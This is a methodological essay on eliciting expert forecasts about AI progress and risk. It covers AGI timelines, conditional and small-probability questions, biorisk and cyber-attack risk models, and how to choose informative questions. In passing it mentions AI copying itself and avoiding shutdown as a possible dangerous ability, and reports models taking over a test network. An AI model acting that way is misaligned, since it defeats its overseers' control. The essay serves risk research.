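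Some experts think the event may never happen. Someone who gives it a 70% chance of ever happening cannot name a year by which it has a 90% chance. If the form accepts only a number, that person has to invent one. The usual analysis has a similar problem, because the surveys of AI researchers fit each person's three answers with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that always reaches 100% eventually. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues warn that this probably makes the combined curve too steep, and that readers should be careful with its far end.

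The form should accept "never" for any quantile and define it as either "impossible" or "not before 2100". Epoch AI's "after 2100" is an acceptable answer. If some people answer "never", the organiser can still find the group's median by placing them after everyone who gave a year.

### The two-step AGI question

The monthly panel's question was split in two to allow for the answer "never". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

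The definition required a commercially available system that could outperform professionals at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. (A footnote in the same post describes a higher standard, beating *top* human performance on most such tasks, for which an expert could reasonably give a later year.)

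The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's heading for this result mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A reader could take that to mean a 50% chance by 2050, but the year assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The chain rule gives the probability without that assumption:

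$$P(\text{by year } t) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by year } t \mid \text{before 2100}).$$

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$, which happens around 2057 if the conditional probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the years are medians from separate questions and may come from different experts.

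The gap grows as the first probability falls. An expert who gives only a 40% chance before 2100 could still answer 2050 to the second question. That expert's overall probability would not reach 50% by any year this century, although "median 2050" sounds the same as before.

Like the panel's earlier question about rapid progress, this one is about a vote, so the 80% depends partly on how panellists expect each other to judge. In an example from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely should give a "rapid" verdict a 36% chance, because the panel might reach that verdict even if progress hasn't been rapid. Asking panellists separately how likely the event itself is would show how large this effect is.

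### Turning dates into yearly rates

Suppose an expert says there is a 20% chance that an AI will pass the beginner-team trial within 5 years and a 60% chance that one will within 15. These forecasts imply a chance of about 4.4% a year for the first 5 years and, if no AI has passed by then, about 6.7% a year for the next 10.

After five years, the chance that no AI has passed is 80%. After 15 years it is 40%. So if the first five years go by without success, the chance of success in the next ten is 50%. If $F_1$ is the probability of success by time $t_1$ and $F_2$ the probability by a later time $t_2$, the average rate between them is

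$$r = \frac{\ln(1-F_1) - \ln(1-F_2)}{t_2 - t_1}.$$

For the first five years, $F_1 = 0$ and $F_2 = 0.2$, so the rate is $0.223/5$, or about 4.5% a year. For the next ten it is $\ln(0.8/0.4)/10$, or about 7% a year. These are continuous rates, like continuously compounded interest. If there has been no success before a given year, the chance of success within that year is slightly lower than the rate, at 4.4% in the first period and 6.7% in the second.

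The rate has therefore risen by more than half. The expert may have meant that, perhaps because better cameras are on the way, or may have reasoned that 15 years is three times as long as five and multiplied 20% by three. At a steady rate, the chance of no success after 15 years would be $0.8^3 = 51\%$, so the chance of success would be 49%. An expert who keeps adding 20 points every five years reaches 80% after 20 years, which implies a rate of 14% a year over the last five, and reaches 100% after 25.

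| Within 5 years | Within 15 years | Rate at first | Rate later | What the expert would have to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 4.5% | 6.9% | Success becomes more likely each year |
| 20% | 49% | 4.5% | 4.5% | The chance stays the same |
| 20% | 30% | 4.5% | 1.3% | It happens soon or probably not for a long time |
| 20% | 15% | 4.5% | None | Nothing possible, since the total cannot fall |

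The answers in the third row are unusual but defensible. An expert might think that current methods will either succeed within a few years or stop producing progress, leaving a long wait for new ones. The organiser should show experts the rates, which a survey form can calculate instantly, and ask whether they meant them.

The same check works on published results. For all tasks, the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, or about 3% a year both before and after 2027. For all occupations, it gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, or about 0.75% a year both before and after 2037. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" cut the yearly rate to about a quarter. Such steady rates are also odd, since many researchers probably expect the chance to change as the technology improves. Combining the answers of people who disagree can hide such changes, so the organiser should check each expert's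 answers separately.

### What the forecast assumes

What AI can do in ten years depends on laws and company decisions as well as research. Governments might limit the largest training runs, or developers might agree to slow down. If the question does not mention these possibilities, one expert will allow for them and another will forecast what would happen without them.

The 2023 survey told respondents to assume no "major negative disruption" to science, but it is unclear whether this rules out a deliberate slowdown. Respondents would presumably count a war as such a disruption, but they might not count a slowdown, especially if they think it would be a good idea.

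The organisers can ask about the slowdown separately. Suppose an expert gives a 25% chance that a binding limit on training will be in force for at least a year before 2031. The expert thinks an AI will pass the trial by 2031 with a probability of 50% if there is no such limit and 20% if there is. The overall forecast is

$$0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.425.$$

A colleague with the same beliefs who ignores the possibility of a limit will say 50%. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for another reason, which is that an official deciding whether to support a limit needs to know how much it would change the forecast. An overall 42.5% does not show that. The limit needs its own resolution criteria, because "a slowdown" is as vague as "meaningful assistance". Experts should also know that the difference between 50% and 20% is not purely the effect of the limit, because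 governments may be more likely to impose one when progress is already fast.

Surveys also differ in which systems count. In the 2023 survey, a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. The two-step AGI question counted only commercially available systems and required most of the panel to agree. A laboratory might become able to build a system in 2030, finish it in 2031, release it in 2032 and convince the panel in 2034. Experts who all expected this would answer 2030 under the 2023 survey's definition and 2034 under the AGI question's.

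### Tests and baselines that change

Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so experts asked to forecast a score years ahead may give similar answers even when they disagree about how soon AI will reach it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median expert on the monthly panel expected AI to score 75% in 2030, but Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts expected at least 90%. One of those experts might have expected AI to reach 90% within a year and another only in 2030. Asking for the year in which AI first scores 90% would show this difference.

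Organisations also revise their tests. The question should specify which version to use, a substitute in case that version becomes unavailable, and who would then decide the outcome. If no fair substitute exists, the organisers should cancel the question.

Surveys often show experts a current figure, called a baseline, so that they do not have to look it up, but this figure may be wrong. When panellists forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, they saw a baseline of 2%, from an early version of a paper. A later version gave a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% was nine times the baseline they saw but only about four times the revised one. Given the revised baseline, an expert who multiplied it by nine might have answered 37%, while one who added 16 points would have answered 20%.

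A correct baseline can also go out of date during a survey. The eighth wave gave experts a METR time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success, but three days before it closed, METR published a result of just over three hours. Organisers should record what each expert saw and when they answered, and let everyone revise their answers if a figure changes.

### Very small probabilities

Some of the disasters that people fear from AI may be very unlikely, though AI gaining the ability to direct a beginner team within ten years is not. Such small probabilities are hard to elicit because an error that would hardly matter at 40% can change the answer a thousandfold.

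In research connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million.

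The first of those falls is by a factor of 750,000. A government would probably treat AI as an emergency if it believed the estimate of 2%, but might ignore AI if it believed the estimate of 1 in 30 million.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the scale, so it cannot show which mattered more. The examples may have lowered the answers, but the percentage scale may also have raised the earlier ones, because people tend to think of percentages as whole numbers. Experiments with other unlikely hazards suggest that the scale alone can affect answers. People gave very different estimates on a "1 in x" scale than on an "x in 100,000" scale, even when they could see comparison risks.

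It is unclear how strongly this applies to experts. Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and training in numbers might reduce the effect. They also note that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities, and take this as a sign that more examples would not lower the answers drastically. This is weak evidence, because people who are already worried are likely to think about the risks more. Even if the effect on experts were a thousand times smaller, it could still change an answer by a factor of 750.

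Smaller changes in wording do affect experts' answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Others, asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control future AI, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The groups had 1,321 and 661 people, so the difference in means is unlikely to be due to chance. More likely, the mention of losing control brought a vivid scenario to mind. All these respondents answered in percentages, so the result does not show how they would have answered in the form "1 in X".

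Asking people about an unlikely event may distort their answers. According to a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to think about the event.

Careful calculation does not entirely solve the problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is

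$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011,$$

or about 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. An expert who gives a tiny probability should therefore also say how likely the reasoning is to be wrong, and what the probability would be then.

The choice of format can prevent some misunderstandings. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700", because some readers take the larger number for the larger risk. A form could show each answer in several formats as the expert types it, so that 0.2% also appears as 1 in 500 and as 200 in 100,000. The organisers should give all the experts the same examples, covering both likely and unlikely events, and have a randomly chosen half answer on a different scale. If the two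 halves' answers differ by a factor of a hundred, the report should give both results rather than an average.

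## Asking how much an ability would raise the risk of harm

Suppose the trial takes place in 2029 and 14 of the 20 AI-directed teams succeed. An official then has to decide how much to worry about dangerous procedures. The result shows that an AI can direct beginners, but not how many people would use such an AI to hurt others or how often they would do so without being caught.

### Why ability and harm need separate questions

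An expert who gives disaster a low probability may think that the ability is a long way off, or that it will arrive soon and do little damage. A single question about disaster doesn't show which the expert believes. This matters because a trial showing that an AI has the ability should alarm only an expert who thought it was a long way off.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a disagreement of this kind in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The median sceptic gave 0.12%. Yet the groups gave similar median chances, 88% for the worried group and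 90% for the sceptics, that by 2100 AI would outthink people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Nearly all of their disagreement was therefore about what would happen after AI gained that ability. If a catastrophe requires such an AI, these medians imply that the chance of catastrophe once it exists is roughly 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that divides the problem once more:

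$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{ability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

This is the chain rule again. AI researchers can help estimate the first factor, but the second calls for people who study terrorists and criminals. The formula counts only harm that comes through the ability. Epidemics can start without AI, so an estimate of the total risk also needs the risk in a world where the ability does not exist.

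### Asking about harm directly

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about the harm itself. In three rounds in late 2025, they divided their probability among five levels of harm for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, looking five years ahead. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts answered once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic safeguards.

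Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe from "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" was 21.5%, and 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. With safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

Direct questions suit that study's purpose of ranking many risks on one scale. They are less useful for tracking a particular ability, because the 21.5% combines the chance that the capabilities arrive with the chance that they then do harm. The category is also very broad, since it includes deception, persuasion, hacking and weapons development.

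The categories also overlap, so readers cannot add the risks up. Saeri and colleagues point out, for example, that an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each, six had a 5% chance each, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 89%. If the categories mostly describe the same few disasters, the chance could be little more than 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

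### The 2025 biorisk study

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters conditional questions about biological risk. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most of the rest knew only biosecurity. More than three-quarters had a doctorate.

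Everyone first gave the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then gave it again for each of thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. According to a memo on the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, each scenario supposed that AI had achieved a certain test result in the first quarter of 2026.

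| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Some of the other scenarios produced increases about as large as the one for the troubleshooting test, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

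The second row is higher than the third, which is odd because answering written questions well is a much weaker achievement than getting half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The difference may be noise, since these are medians of 46 people's answers. Some experts may also have taken the test result as a sign that AI in general was moving fast.

The first safeguard was for AI companies to keep their most capable models closed, so that nobody else could download and alter them, and to protect them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). The second was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. In the experts' forecasts, the two together removed about nine-tenths of the increase. For the 0.4% figure, experts assumed that both safeguards were in place, so it leaves out the chance that governments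 never pass such a law.

The study also asked when AI would reach each result, and most experts expected this between 2030 and 2040. The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which AI had to beat the best of five teams of virologists. The institute then worked with the testing organisation SecureBio to have virologists take the test, and compared their scores with those of existing models. OpenAI's o3 could already match the top team in April 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a summary of the study, says the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thought AI had probably also met the condition of a second scenario, about long written answers.

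The *Virology Capabilities Test* covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image, and experts got 21.1% right on the text-only part. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists on that part. The experts' low score shows that the questions are very hard, but like other short troubleshooting questions, they test knowledge and not laboratory work.

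### Checking one expert's answers

Let $A$ be the event that AI has the ability by the stated date, $\neg A$ the event that it does not, and $H$ the harm. An expert's overall probability of harm has to satisfy

$$P(H) = P(A)\,P(H \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(H \mid \neg A).$$

Suppose one expert gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI has the ability. The last term cannot be negative, so $P(A) \times 1.5\%$ can be at most 0.3%, and

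$$P(A) \leq \frac{0.3}{1.5} = 20\%.$$

Even 20% is hard to defend. It leaves no risk at all for a world without the ability, and laboratories can have accidents whether or not AI improves. If the expert thinks the risk in that world is 0.2%, the chance of the ability has to be

$$P(A) = \frac{0.3 - 0.2}{1.5 - 0.2} \approx 7.7\%.$$

That would fit the dates in the biorisk study, since someone who expects AI to match the virologists after 2030 should see little chance that it will by early 2026.

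To use the check, the organiser must also ask for $P(A)$. An expert who answers 50% contradicts their other two answers, because half of 1.5% is 0.75%, which is already more than the overall risk they gave.

Group medians need not obey the formula, even when every expert does. Here are three imaginary experts whose answers all add up.

| | Ability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
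|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Second expert | 5% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Third expert | 60% | 3% | 1% | 2.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The bottom row would be impossible for one person, but each median comes from whoever is in the middle of that column. So nobody can use the published 0.3% and 1.5% to work out how likely the group thought the ability was, or to accuse the group of inconsistency. The organiser has to run the check on each expert's answers before taking medians.

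### Learning that an ability exists, and bringing it about

"How likely is an epidemic if AI has this ability?" can mean how likely the expert would think an epidemic was after learning that AI has the ability, or how likely an epidemic would be if somebody gave AI the ability and changed nothing else. The answers differ because an expert who learned that AI had the ability would also expect everything that tends to come with it.

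Consider an expert with these beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that AI has the ability | 60% | 10% |
| Annual risk without the ability | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Annual risk with the ability | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The ability adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk whether progress is fast or slow. But on learning that AI has it, the expert should raise the chance of fast progress from 30% to 72%, and fast progress is dangerous for other reasons. The risk given that news is

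$$0.72 \times 1.2\% + 0.28 \times 0.4\% \approx 0.98\%.$$

An expert who learns that AI lacks the ability should give 0.23%. The two answers differ by 0.75 points, which is two and a half times the effect of the ability itself.

An official who has just seen a test result and must decide how much to spend on preparing for epidemics needs the first kind of answer. A developer deciding whether to train the ability out of its models needs the second kind, and would overestimate the benefit if it used the first. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the mathematics for the second kind, a set of rules called do-calculus that predicts the effects of deliberate interventions.

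The question's wording can settle which is meant. For the beginner team, the two versions might read:

> If you learned on 31 December 2029 that at least 12 of the 20 AI-directed teams had succeeded, and learned nothing else, what probability would you give to a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2031?
>
> If developers could remove this one ability from every model and leave AI otherwise as you expect it to be, how much would that change the probability?

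Questions about whole scenarios have the same problem on a larger scale. In the monthly panel's ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, and by 2100 it was 2% and 10%. The institute says the comparison only partly identifies how much risk rapid progress adds. A world with rapid progress might also have weaker laws or a tenser rivalry between countries, and experts can factor those into their answers without saying so.

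### When the condition comes true

The fact that o3 met the condition in the biorisk study doesn't mean the experts should automatically move from 0.3% to 1.5%. The 1.5% was a probability given only the test result, and by the time the result arrived, the experts knew, or could find out, much more.

They knew that the model that had passed was o3. Someone who hadn't expected a pass until the 2030s may have pictured a model better than o3 at nearly everything. If a less capable model can pass, passing is a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed. The Active Site trial supports this reading, because its beginners could use o3, among other models, and did no better on the three core tasks than people with only the internet.

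The early date, however, is a reason to go above 1.5%. AI gained the ability about a year before the date in the scenario and many years before the median forecast, so the models of 2028 may be far more capable than the experts assumed when they answered.

The old 0.3% no longer holds either, because it was an average over worlds with and without the ability, and most of its weight was probably on the worlds without it. It is best to ask the experts again. They have less to guess when the condition describes the result of a full trial than when it gives a test score. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey in which the median was again 0.3%. The median rose to 0.7% on the condition that, in a repeat of the Active Site trial, 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it succeed.

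### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Experts asked how high the risk would be if AI had a given ability must still do a long calculation in their heads. A risk model writes out the calculation so that people can argue about its parts. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built one for epidemics started deliberately by one person or a very small group.

The model assumes that AI has crossed two thresholds. A randomised trial has found that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts has judged attack plans made with AI's help satisfactory. Righetti drew the inputs from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. The first three inputs are as follows.

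| | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus, before | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make the virus, after | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, before | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, after | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

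Multiplying down the columns gives the expected number of attempts a year by people able to succeed in the laboratory, which rises from about 0.017 before (one every 59 years) to 0.19 after (one every five years). PhDs account for about half of these attempts before and less than a tenth after, because most of the increase comes from graduates.

The fourth input is the share of people whom the authorities catch or stop. The fifth is the chance, about 20%, that a released virus starts an epidemic, and the last is the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million.

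Righetti ran simulations that drew each input from a range. The estimated annual probability of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000. AI that reached a third threshold, helping to discover new viruses, would raise expected deaths to 50,000.

Anyone can roughly check the result from its inputs. Righetti's table lists about 67% of the PhDs and 33% of everybody else as stopped by the authorities. With those shares, the rounded inputs give 0.17% before and 2.4% after. If those are instead the shares who get through, the inputs give 0.17% and 1.4%, which is closer to the published totals, so the table's label may be the wrong way round. An exact match is unlikely because the inputs are rounded and the published totals come from a simulation.

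Nearly half of the expected attempts in Righetti's AI scenario depend on a guess about motives, which no laboratory trial can test. Righetti assumes that graduates and others become twice as likely to try once AI can coach them. If their willingness stayed the same, the expected number of attempts would be 0.10 a year instead of 0.19.

In nine simulations out of ten, the annual probability fell between 0.02% and 1.4% before, and between 0.15% and 13% after. Much of this uncertainty comes from factors that both estimates share, such as how easily a released virus spreads, and it largely cancels when one compares them. The large overlap between the ranges is therefore not in itself a reason to doubt that the risk would rise. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% before and 0.6% after, a similar ratio at a slightly lower level.

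None of this can be compared directly with the biorisk study's 0.3%, which also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by states or larger groups.

### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

Righetti's model describes two situations, before and after AI gains the ability. The research organisation SaferAI wanted a model that would estimate the risk at any level of AI ability, and it used benchmark scores to represent the levels. Cyber attacks suit this approach because benchmarks exist and attacks are common enough to provide some data.

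In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) began with one step of one attack. They told experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, then showed them tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its AI could solve. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with an AI that could solve every task.

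The experts assumed that the criminals had full use of the AI. The probability that criminals can get past its safeguards is separate, so a developer that improves its safeguards can change that one number and keep the rest. Although the question was narrow, two experts misread it, and Murray and colleagues dropped their answers.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine complete attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model takes six steps.

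1. The team chooses a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method.
2. It divides the yearly damage into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps, all of which the attacker has to complete.
3. It estimates every factor for a world in which AI is no help, from police, government and industry data, and has a cybersecurity expert review the result.
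4. It picks a benchmark for each factor. One is Cybench and the other is BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.
5. Experts re-estimate each factor for several benchmark levels. For a step in the attack, they give the chance of success assuming that the step before it succeeded.
6. A computer draws values from each expert's ranges many thousands of times and multiplies them, which gives a spread of possible yearly damage.

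Because these factors multiply, modest help with each can together cause a large increase in harm. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The yearly damage is $10 million. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 20%, the success rate from 5% to 7% and the damage per success by 10%, the yearly damage is about 2.2 times as high, even though no single change looks alarming.

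This method requires many judgements. Nine cybersecurity experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The scenario had ten factors and five benchmark levels, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. For all nine scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts.

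In the one scenario that both the model and the human experts covered, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When these probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the experts' estimate of the rise in total risk was in places more than ten times the model's.

The best AI of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI that could solve every benchmark task raised it significantly further. The second case is probably closer to the models of late 2026, two of which took over the UK institute's hardened test network. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario.

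The estimated risk was lower with AI than without it in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the baseline. When most of the expected damage comes from rare, very costly attacks, cutting off the top of the range lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. At least part of the estimated fall in risk is therefore an artefact of the narrower ranges.

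The link from benchmark to risk is the weakest part. The estimated risk from phishing rose the most with 2025 models, but neither benchmark tests how well an AI deceives people, so those estimates are based on hacking scores. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish them so that other experts can say which ones are wrong, which seems the right use for them.

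### Finding the abilities most worth asking about

An organiser can ask only a few conditional questions, and each should be one whose answer would change people's minds. A condition that would raise the forecast sharply may be less useful than one that would raise it slightly but is more likely to occur. Suppose an expert gives some disaster a 1% chance. One possible test result would raise this to 10%, but the expert sees only a 1% chance of that result. Another would raise it only to 2%, but the expert sees a 40% chance of that result. Counting the small falls if the results do not occur, the expert's estimate should move by an average of 0.18 percentage points for the first question and 0.8 for the second.

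In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to find good questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift that probability a lot. One event could lead to others, so the events formed a branching diagram, or tree. The team turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if the event happened and if it did not.

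The team scored each question by its value of information, which measures how far the forecaster expects the answer to move their belief. It expressed this as a share of the most that any question could achieve, the value of being told for certain how things will turn out. One common way to calculate such a share uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the answer is known:

$$h(x) = -x\ln x - (1-x)\ln(1-x).$$

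If $u$ is the forecaster's current probability of disaster, $q$ the chance of the event, and $u_1$ and $u_0$ the probabilities of disaster with and without it, the share is

$$\frac{h(u) - q\,h(u_1) - (1-q)\,h(u_0)}{h(u)}.$$

The adversarial collaboration provides two sets of forecasts to test this on. A worried participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%; without the event, it rises to 29.7%. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and sees a 20% chance of an event that would raise it to 3.37%; without the event, it falls to 0.41%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes questions like these as 5–10% as informative as an oracle, and the formula gives 5% for the worried participant and 9% for the sceptic. A version based on the Brier score would give only 1.4% for the sceptic's question, because squared errors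 change very little when a forecast moves from 1% to 3%. For rare disasters, the choice of measure can therefore determine which question ranks higher.

Most questions score far below 5%. The best in the tree study, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and a poor response to them, scored 6.34%, and the fifth best scored 1.37%. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That ratio is very uncertain because there were only eight raters, but nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular questions. The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions.

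The top question is a poor warning, because many people will have died by the time it resolves "yes". The superforecasters tended to favour questions about concrete harm like this one, while the experts preferred questions about advanced abilities and about whether developers can control their systems. An organiser who wants time to act should probably choose a question about an earlier event, even if it scores somewhat lower.

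Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions whose answers would also bring the two sides closer together. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group spent 31. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said they would worry more if this happened, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but would respect a demonstration. Worried participants said they would worry less if years of progress went by without such a demonstration. The institute still expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

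There is a mathematical reason why such gaps are hard to close. If two people give the same probability to an event, then on average its outcome leaves the gap between them at least as wide as before, because neither can expect their own view to move in a particular direction. A question can narrow the gap only if they disagree about the answer beforehand. Suppose a worried expert gives a 60% chance that a test will find some ability, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it does and 10% if it does not. A sceptic gives the test a 10% chance, with risks of 5% and 0.5%. Today they stand at 22% and about 1%. If the true chance of a positive result lies halfway between their forecasts, at 35%, the expected gap after the test is

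$$0.35 \times 25 + 0.65 \times 9.5 \approx 15 \text{ points}.$$

This is why general progress in AI was a poor topic to ask the two groups about, since they already had similar expectations for it. A question is more likely to change someone's mind if it asks about a specific ability that can be visibly tested and that only one group would bet on.

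## Choosing experts and running the elicitation

Nobody has watched an AI direct a team of beginners through eight weeks of laboratory work, so nobody is an expert on it in the ordinary sense. AI researchers, plant scientists and generalist forecasters each know something relevant, and which of them to ask depends on the question.

### Which question needs which knowledge

| Question | Whom to ask |
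|---|---|
| Will an AI pass the test of diagnosing faults from photographs by July 2029? | AI researchers who have seen some of the photographs |
| Will at least 12 of the 20 AI-directed teams succeed? | AI researchers and plant scientists, preferably after they have talked to each other |
| Will teams with the AI do at least 30 percentage points better than teams without it? | The same people, plus teachers of beginners, because half of the answer is how well unaided teams do |
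| Will the trial take place? | People who have run or paid for such trials, and generalist forecasters |
| How likely is an epidemic if AI has the ability? | Specialists in laboratory accidents and biological attacks, and forecasters who are used to small probabilities |

Someone who knows a task well may not know how well beginners do it. Experts overestimated how many of the unaided beginners in the Active Site trial would succeed. A technician who supervises first-year practical classes might have given a more accurate estimate than a professor.

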